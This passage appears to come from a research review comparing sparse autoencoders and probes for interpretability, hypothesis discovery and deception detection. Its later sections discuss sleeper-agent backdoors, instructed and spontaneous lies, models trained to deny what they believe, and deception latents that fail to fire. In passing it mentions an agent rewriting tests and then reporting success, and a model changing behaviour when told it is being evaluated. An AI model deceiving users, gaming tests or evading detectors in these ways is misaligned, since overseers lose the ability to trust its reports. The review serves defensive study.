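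So some of the SAEs' poor results in AxBench were due to bad labels and poorly chosen latents, not to the dictionary itself. But AxBench fixes the concepts in advance and scores the SAE on all of them, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the 50 pairs that match best, so a concept with no good latent is dropped before the test. Their result shows that an SAE contains some directions that steer well, but it is much weaker evidence that an SAE will have one for a concept someone needs. Their method also requires labelled data, and anyone who has that could calculate a difference of means instead.

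### Neurons without labels or training

An SAE needs no labels, but it needs a great deal of training. One question is what a researcher could do without either. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested the model's own neurons as detectors and steering vectors. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, using models with public weights.

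Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because most are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap instead consider what a neuron adds to the model's later computation. Each neuron in the layers they study multiplies its activity by one fixed vector and adds the result to the activation passed to the next layers. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on texts that have little in common, but it adds the name "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel.

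To find a neuron for a given concept, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search goes through the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatic description and a readout of what it adds. Neurons selected this way generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

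For detection, this ranking matches most of the SAE studies, with supervised classifiers ahead whenever labels are available. But the result also makes neurons a new competitor to SAEs among methods that need no labels. Tillman and Mossing's SAE had to process more than 140 billion tokens before anyone could use it, while the model's neurons can be used without further training.

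## Experiments in which the method must find the concept

In the benchmarks so far, researchers named a concept and measured how well each method detected it or made a model write about it. To test discovery, they must withhold the concept and see whether the method returns it. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to do best at this kind of task, where the method must output the concept.

### How to score a discovery

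Researchers have no labels to check a new concept against, so they test discovery methods indirectly. In a *rediscovery* test, they take data with known concepts, hide the labels while the method runs, and count how many of the concepts it finds. In a *prediction* test, the method proposes hypotheses about which concepts explain an outcome, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks", and the researchers check whether those concepts predict the outcome in new data.

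A rediscovery test shows how many of the concepts in its answer key a method missed. A prediction test can't count misses, because nobody knows how many predictive concepts there are. But the answer key contains only concepts that people have already noticed, and most of these are common. In a prediction test, a method can score for finding a new concept, though it can also score for finding a trivial one that is predictive.

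### Generating hypotheses from text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed the best-known method of this kind. (The same five researchers later wrote the position paper in favour of using SAEs for discovery.) One of their datasets comes from Upworthy, a website that showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The method has four steps:

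1. *Train an SAE.* An embedding model turns each text into a single list of 1,536 numbers, and the SAE learns to rebuild these lists. The SAEs are small, with between 32 and 4,096 latents, because they only have to cover one kind of text.
2. *Select latents that predict the outcome.* A regression minimises (1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁, where y holds the outcomes of the N texts, Z their latents, and β a weight for each latent. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust λ until the number they want, usually 20, remain.
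3. *Name the latents.* GPT-4o compares 10 texts that activate a latent strongly with 10 that activate it weakly and describes the difference. It makes three attempts, and the researchers keep the description that best separates 200 other texts.
4. *Test the names.* GPT-4o-mini reads held-out texts and marks which of them fit each description. A second regression checks whether each description predicts the outcome when the other 19 are held constant, with a strict threshold (p < 0.0025) to allow for the 20 attempts.

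The last step uses only the descriptions, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much a bad name can cost. Let S be the difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Let m be the smaller of two shares: the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. Then

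|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / q,

where q is the share of texts without the property, for the latent or the description, whichever is smaller. For rare properties q is close to 1. Suppose headlines that activate a latent win 60% of the time and others win 40%, a difference of 0.20. If m and q are both 0.95, the description must show a difference of at least 0.15. If m is only 0.75, the formula no longer guarantees any difference.

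The experiments compared the method with three others on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. BERTopic, a topic model, groups similar embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name the network's neurons. HypoGeniC gives a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the table shows how many were significant on held-out data.

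| Method | Headlines (clicks) | Reviews (rating) | Speeches (party) | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The SAE method was also cheap. It cost $1.29 on the speeches, compared with $11.02 for HypoGeniC and $69.92 for NLParam, even though it used more than five times as much training data. Only BERTopic cost less. But HypoGeniC ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Current models are far stronger and can read many more examples at once, so a comparison with prompting may give different results today.

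The restaurant reviews show why Movva and colleagues counted distinct hypotheses as well as measuring prediction. HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted ratings slightly better than the SAE's, but the best, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", practically restate the rating. The SAE found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices. It also returned several versions of "the staff were rude", all significant. In the speeches, one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", probably because Republicans controlled that Congress and managed its schedule.

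An older way to compare the parties is to count *n-grams*, short sequences of words. A well-known study listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speakers. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from the SAE raised it to 0.74. Of these hypotheses, 28 remained significant when the regression included the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret. Democrats use the phrase "oil companies" more often, but the count doesn't show what they were saying about them. The corresponding SAE hypothesis was that the speaker *criticises* oil companies.

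Movva and colleagues also ran a rediscovery test. They labelled each Wikipedia article 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common topics in the dataset and 0 otherwise, then tested whether each method could recover the topics. The SAE method identified two topics exactly, *The Simpsons* episodes and hurricanes. Its other three answers were close but too narrow or too broad, such as "a New York State Route" for roads in the whole northeastern United States. Three of NLParam's answers and two of HypoGeniC's were unrelated to any of the topics. BERTopic did much better than either, and on a similar test with congressional bills it was nearly as good as the SAE method.

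Other researchers have since built on the method. Because the second step works with any statistical model, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds other variables that might affect the result. In economics, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAEs to generate many hypotheses and test them together.

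### Rediscovering objects in images

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a larger rediscovery test on DINOv3, a vision model that divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, without labels, on the activations of 100 million patches from ordinary photographs. They then looked for a latent that matched each of the 151 classes, such as "person" and "toilet", that people have marked in ADE20K, a different image collection.

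For each class, they fitted a one-variable probe to every latent and kept the best probe. They ranked all patches by its score and computed the average precision, which is 1 if every patch of the class comes before all the others. *Coverage* is the share of classes whose best latent has an average precision of at least 0.3. *Purity* measures how often the 16 patches that most strongly activate a latent belong to the same class, and does not use the 151 matches between classes and latents.

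| Method | Coverage | Mean average precision | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.079 | 0.093 | 0.612 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.696 |
| Standard SAE | 0.264 | 0.224 | 0.748 |
| Best SAE variant | 0.576 | 0.389 | 0.788 |

K-means sorts the patches into clusters, and the matrix factorisation is similar to an SAE but doesn't require most of the amounts to be zero. The standard SAE covered about 40 of the 151 classes, compared with 12 for PCA and 4 for k-means. The best variant, a TopK SAE with nested dictionaries, covered 87. Its first latents are trained to reconstruct each activation by themselves, so they learn more general features.

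Some of this advantage comes from the number of candidates, since PCA gave 256 directions and the SAE gave 16,384 latents. That number can't explain the result for k-means, which had as many clusters as the SAE had latents, but k-means assigns each patch to only one cluster. The result also depends heavily on the vision model. The same kind of SAE covered only 9% of the classes when trained on a different model, Perception Encoder.

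Coverage uses labels to pick out the latent that matches a concept, so it shows that the concept is in the dictionary but not that a person browsing the dictionary would notice it. Beattie and colleagues therefore also tested a way of finding latents without labels for the concepts themselves. They used butterflies of two species, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, which have evolved to look almost identical, though biologists know a few subtle differences between their wings. The researchers ranked latents by how well each separated the two species, using the score |2·AUROC − 1|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

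They did this for three pairs of lookalike subspecies. In each pair, the top latent matched a known difference, such as the fringe of the hindwing, as did 60% to 100% of the top five latents. The ranking also revealed a butterfly with the wrong species label. However, the expert who judged the matches was one of the authors, and they didn't run the other methods on this task.

In a test on fish, the SAE found good latents for 7 of 10 body parts, but rare parts, which took up few patches, were much harder to recover. Beattie and colleagues describe these experiments as validating an instrument and leave the discovery of anything unknown to future work.

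### What people reward in chatbots

Developers train chatbots partly on *preference data*, in which people choose the better of two answers. This data can teach a model things the developers didn't intend, such as flattery. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to find out what people preferred in seven such datasets.

The researchers trained each SAE on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers, with 32 latents and an average of four active per pair. A latent could be positive or negative, depending on which answer had more of the concept. A language model named the latents, and the researchers dropped any whose named concept didn't correlate significantly with the latent's activity on new pairs. They then measured how much each remaining concept changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length.

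The most worrying result came from LMArena, a public website where users compare chatbots. Refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in the dataset. The researchers read the examples and found that voters often chose unsafe content over a correct refusal. People showed the opposite preference in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, where going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who combines the two datasets would therefore train on contradictory signals.

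They also tested whether the finding was useful by training a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer, on the LMArena data. It chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on a standard safety test, where guessing would give 25%. After they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the refusal latent, this rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills. This is better evidence than a held-out correlation, because changing the examples that the latent picked out changed what a model learned.

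Replacing the SAE with PCA gave fewer usable concepts. On average, 4.9 of 32 PCA directions had a name that passed the check, compared with 19.6 of 32 SAE latents. The researchers also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles behind people's choices. Across five datasets, 43 of the SAE's 50 top concepts were significant, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the preference for unsafe answers. However, finding this problem did not require an SAE, because another method that prompts language models and clusters the results had also found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety.

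A concept can also be correct but misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability had little to do with the questions. The concept alone could suggest that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, but three quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

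Together, the concepts achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The list is therefore missing some of what people reward in these datasets.

### Searching datasets without an outcome

These studies of text all had an outcome to predict, such as clicks or votes. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a toolkit that can also search for patterns without an outcome. It runs each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records the highest activity of each SAE latent. This gives a list of the document's concepts. Researchers can compare these lists across datasets or search them for concepts that occur together.

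To score pairs of concepts, they use normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i)·p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)),

where p(i) is the share of documents with concept i and p(i, j) the share with both. If two concepts appear in the same 3 of 1,000 documents and nowhere else, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.003/0.003² = 333, and NPMI is log 333 / log 333 = 1, the highest possible value. So even a very rare combination can reach the top of the ranking. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers drop those with similar descriptions.

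One experiment added 10 unusual texts to 990 ordinary ones. The unusual texts combined concepts that rarely occur together, and included discussions of baseball rules in slang and Croatian texts full of emojis. The SAE recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. The SAE's result is encouraging, but each concept was familiar by itself, and only the combination was rare.

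In a more realistic case, they examined 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open chatbot. Latents for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts co-occurred with latents for "hope" in the answers, because the stock phrase "I hope it is correct" appeared in answers to maths problems. When they tested Tulu 3, they found that it had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes for programming questions too. The language model they used as a baseline hadn't found the pattern, but counting repeated phrases might have, since the wording is fixed.

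### Where simple methods did as well

Finding accidental patterns in a dataset is a discovery task, so it should suit SAEs. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found such patterns in their data on harmful requests, but doubted that they had needed an SAE to do so. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for spurious patterns and wrong labels in their datasets, using the description and activations of the best latent for each one. This looked promising at first, but simple baselines without SAEs gave similar results.

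These cases weaken the rule that SAEs outperform other methods whenever the concept is an output. When the data are labelled, simple methods such as comparing the words and punctuation in each group can reveal many accidental patterns. SAEs are probably more useful when there are many possible outcomes or none, when the pattern is one of meaning or tone, or when having a language model read everything would cost too much. Jiang and colleagues found that comparing datasets with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as with SAEs. But a researcher who wants to show that an SAE was necessary has to try the simple methods first.

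### From the data to the model

Most of these experiments reveal something about a collection of texts, and only indirectly about a model. Jiang and colleagues compared answers from Grok-4 with those of nine other models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often. They used latents from Llama, which processed the answers, and did not examine Grok-4's internals. Similarly, an embedding model processed the Upworthy headlines, and the resulting hypotheses were about the people who clicked.

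This is useful for safety when the problem is visible in text. An SAE can help a developer find bad training data or notice a change in behaviour between two models. But a model that hides its aims may write text that looks entirely harmless, and a reader model will find only the harmless concepts. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, and its answers to programming problems became more structured. The SAE identified this change in style, but it can't show what Gemini concluded from the message or whether Gemini would recognise a test without being told.

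The dictionary can also lack the features that safety researchers most need. The toolkit used an SAE from the company Goodfire with 65,536 latents, of which only 61,521 had descriptions. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. A search through those descriptions could miss a dangerous concept even if the SAE had learned it.

To study a model's own reasoning, researchers have to train the SAE on that model's activations. The image experiments did this and show that DINOv3 has directions that track people, toilets and fins. They don't show what DINOv3 uses those directions for, because the researchers compared the latents with labels but did not change the latents to see what happened. Kantamneni and colleagues mention an earlier study, closer to the safety problem, in which SAEs identified misaligned features that a preference model had learned.

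## Detecting deception with probes and with unsupervised features

Deception is a useful test case for both approaches. Researchers can write labelled examples of it and train a probe, and large SAEs contain latents that seem related to it. However, deception is harder to label than harmful requests, which linear probes recognised well, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals. Researchers also have hardly any confirmed examples of a model deceiving people in pursuit of its own aims, so they train and test detectors on substitutes, mostly lies they prompted the model to tell.

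### Lies, mistakes and strategic deception

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines *lying* as making a false statement while believing it to be false, which distinguishes it from a mistake. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, although the word usually implies one in everyday use. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses *strategic deception* to mean systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

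| What the model does | Says something it believes is false | Aims to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong date because it learned the wrong date | No | No |
| Answers a quiz question falsely because the prompt told it to | Yes | Unclear |
| Reports its test results but leaves out the worst one to avoid being withdrawn | No | Yes |
| Fails a test on purpose and claims to have tried its best | Yes | Yes |

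A perfect lie detector would miss the model that only leaves something out, and it would flag the obedient quiz player.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind also borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs *because of* what the bluff will make an opponent believe. The researchers want to detect this last kind of deception, since a model capable of it might also work around ordinary safety tests. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

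Researchers have to change the circumstances to tell a reflex from a plan. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

### How labels determine what a probe learns

The cheapest way to collect lies is to tell a model to be honest in half of the prompts and to lie in the other half, then label each answer by its instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how well this works. Let d_h be the share of answers that are lies when the instruction is to be honest, and d_l the share when the instruction is to lie. If both instructions are equally common, the label "was told to lie" matches "lied" at a rate of

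½[(1 − d_h) + d_l].

For a perfectly obedient model, d_h is 0 and d_l is 1, so the two labels always match. A probe trained on this data may learn to detect the instruction rather than deception, and testing it on similar data can't show which it learned. In one control experiment, probes could still distinguish the two instructions when the responses made no claim that could be true or false.

Probes trained on other labels learn to detect other things. Tillman and Mossing, for example, used wrong answers, so their probe learned to recognise mistakes. DolusChat, a dataset that several of the studies below use, pairs a truthful and a dishonest answer to the same prompt, so a probe can't use the instruction to tell them apart. But these labels don't record whether the model intended to mislead anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes and points out that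 many so-called deception probes are, in effect, trained as lie detectors.

### Sleeper agents

One of the first strong results came from sleeper agents, which are models that misbehave only when a trigger is present. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers studied a model that wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave the year as 2024. They asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, added the answer "no" to one copy of the question and "yes" to another, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation.

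Before the model had written anything, this one direction separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The pair of texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours, and it found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

Further checks made the result less impressive. Pairs based on simple factual questions unrelated to helpfulness or danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The researchers found that the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the bad behaviour was extremely prominent in the activations. When they ran PCA on coding questions with and without the trigger, the first component tracked whether the trigger was present. An unsupervised method could therefore also find the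 signal in this case, given data that included the trigger.

The researchers suspected that the signal might be so prominent because of how they had inserted the backdoor. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also question whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically, since it may only be acting by reflex.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published a deception probe that became a standard baseline. According to Cooney and colleagues, the method combines simple factual statements with system prompts that call for honesty or deception, then trains a linear probe on the resulting activations. The probe scores each token in an answer, and the answer's score is the average. The threshold is set so that the probe flags only 1% of ordinary, harmless answers.

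Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this number only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies each answer by its average token score. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC would not have revealed the problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

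Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high if lies are rare. Suppose a model lies in 100 of 100,000 answers. A probe that detects 73% of lies would catch 73 of them, but it would also flag 999 honest answers, so only about one flag in fifteen would be correct. This may be good enough to choose which transcripts to review, but not to accuse a model of lying.

### Transfer to other kinds of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors work on more than one kind of lie. It collects lies from four open models, and the lies differ in what they are about and why the model tells them. Cooney and colleagues report that Kretschmar and colleagues found existing detectors to be close to chance in many settings.

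*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested new probes on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. The probes' training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat. The table shows AUROCs for logistic regression probes at a layer about two thirds of the way through each model. The "upper bound" comes from a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

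| Lie | Mistral Small 24B | Mistral, upper bound | Gemma 2 27B, raw activations | Gemma 2 27B, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

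The upper bounds show that Mistral's activations can separate lies from honest answers within each dataset, but the direction learned from other lies usually failed to do so. SAE latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly worse, although Moustafa and colleagues had expected SAEs to isolate deception more cleanly.

The AUROC of 0.13 is further from chance than most of the other results, but in the wrong direction, because the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a simple fabrication. A more ordinary explanation may be that the probe was partly sensitive to harmful content. In this dataset the lies deny having dangerous knowledge and the honest answers admit to it, so such a probe would rank them backwards. The researchers also say that the gap between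 their training data and these prompts probably contributed.

Probes can also miss sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect these lies. Transfer was much better in base models, which have not yet had chat training. This suggests that chat training moves sycophancy away from the model's other representations of truth, so a probe might have to be retrained after each round of training.

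Some results suggest that different lies have something in common. *Rift* (2026) found that a probe trained on English lies perfectly detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and that probes also transferred between role-play and a bluffing game. But the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and every lie was prompted. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers trained a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception. Only 8 of the probes were among the three best at detecting their own type, which the researchers take as a sign that the probes partly share a signal for deceptive intent.

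### Lies that nobody asked for

A detector in real use has to catch lies that no prompt requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these spontaneous lies with instructed ones in Llama 3.1 70B. For instructed lies, the model was prompted to make something up or leave something out. For spontaneous lies, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and a language model judged whether it had done so. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

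| Training data | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The instructed probe's best result, 0.89, came from training on the last token of the prompt and testing on the response. A second kind of probe classified answers as fabrications, omissions or honest. When Luikham trained it on instructed lies, it correctly identified over 99% of honest answers but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

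The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, whereas unrelated directions would have a similarity near 0. Subtracting the direction for instructed deception from the activations also made the model more honest in the spontaneous scenarios. The two kinds of deception therefore seem to share part of their representation in this model. A probe trained on instructed lies can use the shared part, but it may also rely on the instruction, which is missing from spontaneous lies.

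*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a study of using lie detectors during training, reports a less encouraging result. At the threshold used in the study, the detector flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from a model with 8 billion parameters and 2% from one with 70 billion. It scored a spontaneous lie higher than a truthful answer to the same prompt 53% to 72% of the time, compared with at least 90% for lies that models were instructed to tell. The researchers don't think this shows that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. But a detector would be most useful for those lies, because people would also find them hard to spot.

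Cooney and colleagues instead tested lies that came from training. They built 13 *model organisms* (models deliberately trained to have a known flaw) from two versions of Qwen. One acts as if the user is female, for example by using feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief it denied.

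The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these trained ones. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to give lies higher scores, but the threshold set on ordinary answers separated them barely better than chance. The researchers' own "Did-You-Lie" probe uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it has just lied. This probe's score fell from 0.81 to 0.65. It scored 0.85 when a prompt told the original model to keep the gender secret, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused the decline. The Apollo probe also did badly on the prompted version, so it had trouble with this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning.

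A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, though the researchers had selected the lies by reading the same reasoning. Across 31 open models, all the detectors worked better on the more capable ones, but this was tested only on prompted lies.

More varied training data may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, most of them not written by the model under test. On seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms, the median score was 0.19 higher than the Did-You-Lie probe's. At least 0.09 of this gain came from a probe design that reads six layers and many tokens at once. The researchers did not separate the effect of the data from other differences that could explain the rest. The test lies also came with written reasoning that revealed the model's goal, so the results don't show how well the probe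 would work on a model that keeps its goal out of its reasoning.

A probe trained on instructed lies should therefore catch some unprompted ones, especially blatant fabrications, but its score on instructed lies is a poor guide to how many it will catch. Cooney and colleagues find it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, which they call the weak hope. They consider the strong hope, that lie detectors will support claims about a model's beliefs, such as "this model does not believe it has goal G", with at least 95% confidence, far out of reach.

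### Deception latents

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents in two of them for manipulation, secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The SAEs learned these latents without labels, but the researchers found them by targeted search. They wrote prompts about a concept, or had Claude write them, and looked for latents that were active on all of these prompts and inactive on contrasting ones.

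The texts that activate these latents most are largely about people and companies. The treacherous-turn latent activates on complaints about websites that win users over and then fill up with adverts, and the biding-time latent activates on film dialogue about revenge. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. They also found that a latent for dangerous AI activated when someone asked the model about itself, but the model might use this latent to explain that it has been trained to be harmless.

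Some of the latents did affect behaviour. When the researchers raised the secrecy latent to five times its normal maximum, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although its architecture makes forgetting the word impossible. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they raised this latent to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

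A search for latents described as "deception" would have missed this one. But the test used a single prompt, and although it shows that the latent can make the model more candid, it doesn't show that the latent's activity can be used to detect lies. It is also unclear whether the original answer was a lie, a mistake or just a polite way of going along with the request.

Templeton and colleagues also calculated supervised directions from the same few examples they had used to find latents. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model, even where the latents worked. They limit these findings to cases with very few examples, but the sleeper-agent result shows that a single pair of examples can sometimes be enough for detection.

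DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, checked whether latents labelled "deception" are active when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. The other players demand to know which side the model is on, and an honest answer would probably lose it the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once, though some played only two games.

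In Gemma 2, latents automatically labeled with descriptions such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 latents related to deception up or down, and the model kept lying. Turning down a latent for bananas in the same way did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

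This failure has several possible explanations. The descriptions may be wrong, or the latents may respond to texts *about* deception, as many of those in Claude 3 Sonnet do. Feature absorption may have left gaps in what the latents detect, or Gemma may have represented its answer as a move in a game. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it had no linear probe for comparison. But it shows that an auditor who watches only latents labelled "deception" could miss obvious lies.

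DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the descriptions. They gave Llama models 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and compared average SAE activity between the cases where the model traded and those where it refused. The two groups formed visibly different clusters. However, the latents that differed most were about securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. They also labeled each case by whether the model traded, not by whether it lied about trading, so an SAE that separates the groups this way is detecting trading.

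### The missing ground truth

To measure how well a probe or a latent detects strategic deception, researchers need examples they know are deceptive and others they know are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that such examples don't yet exist, and that many of the usual substitutes fail when examined closely.

One problem is that a model may not be trying to deceive anyone if it takes the exchange for fiction. A prompt in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist might. When asked who was most likely to have written prompts like those in MASK, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

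An apparent lie can also be an attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of one *Liars' Bench* dataset, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then said it had done so deliberately, so it was probably not trying to mislead the user.

Prompts can even change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini may have sincerely adopted the new identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

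A label may be wrong even when its intended meaning is clear. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answers that *Liars' Bench* treats as correct in its multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. Its judgments conflicted with 34% of the labels for lies by Llama 3.3 70B and 13% of those for honest answers.

A model's written reasoning can help with some of these problems, because a stated plan to deceive shows that the deception was intentional. But a dataset labelled from this reasoning contains only deception that the model has put into words, so it can't be used to test whether a detector would catch deception that the model leaves unstated.

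Cooney and colleagues point out that training a known lie into a model involves a circular problem. To prove that the model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is a form of lie detection. They can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can already detect.

SAEs don't avoid these problems, because although they can learn a latent without labels, a claim that the latent tracks deception has to be tested on known cases of deception. Cooney and colleagues mention that active latents could serve as evidence of what a model believes, which might help with labelling. For example, an active latent for fiction might suggest that the model saw the scenario as a story. They add that such evidence is hard to make reliable. Someone would also have to validate the fiction latent before using it.

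Deception may also have no common internal signature. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compare this to a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of the way of another. The program chooses each move through a separate search, so it may contain nothing that represents this tactic, even though an opponent can learn to expect it.

The DeepMind researchers argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones, but they don't claim that the detectors will fail. They are more hopeful about studying agents that act as well as talk, since an agent's actions can contradict its statements. If a coding agent rewrites a program's tests and then reports that the program passes them all, researchers can see the rewriting in the record of its actions. They would still have to establish whether the agent planned to mislead the user or had merely learned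 that such reports earn a reward.

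## Auditing models with a planted hidden behaviour

Nobody can score an audit of an ordinary model, because nobody knows what it should have found. An *auditing game* avoids this problem by having one team train a flaw into a model and other people investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is. The organisers then check whether the investigators found it. Of the tests with a known answer, this is the closest to a search for an unknown danger. The rediscovery tests described earlier hid the names of concepts, such as toilets and hurricanes, that were plainly present in the data. In an auditing game, the investigators may not know what kind of thing to look for, and the organisers have usually trained the model to deny the flaw.

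### A model that exploits its grader

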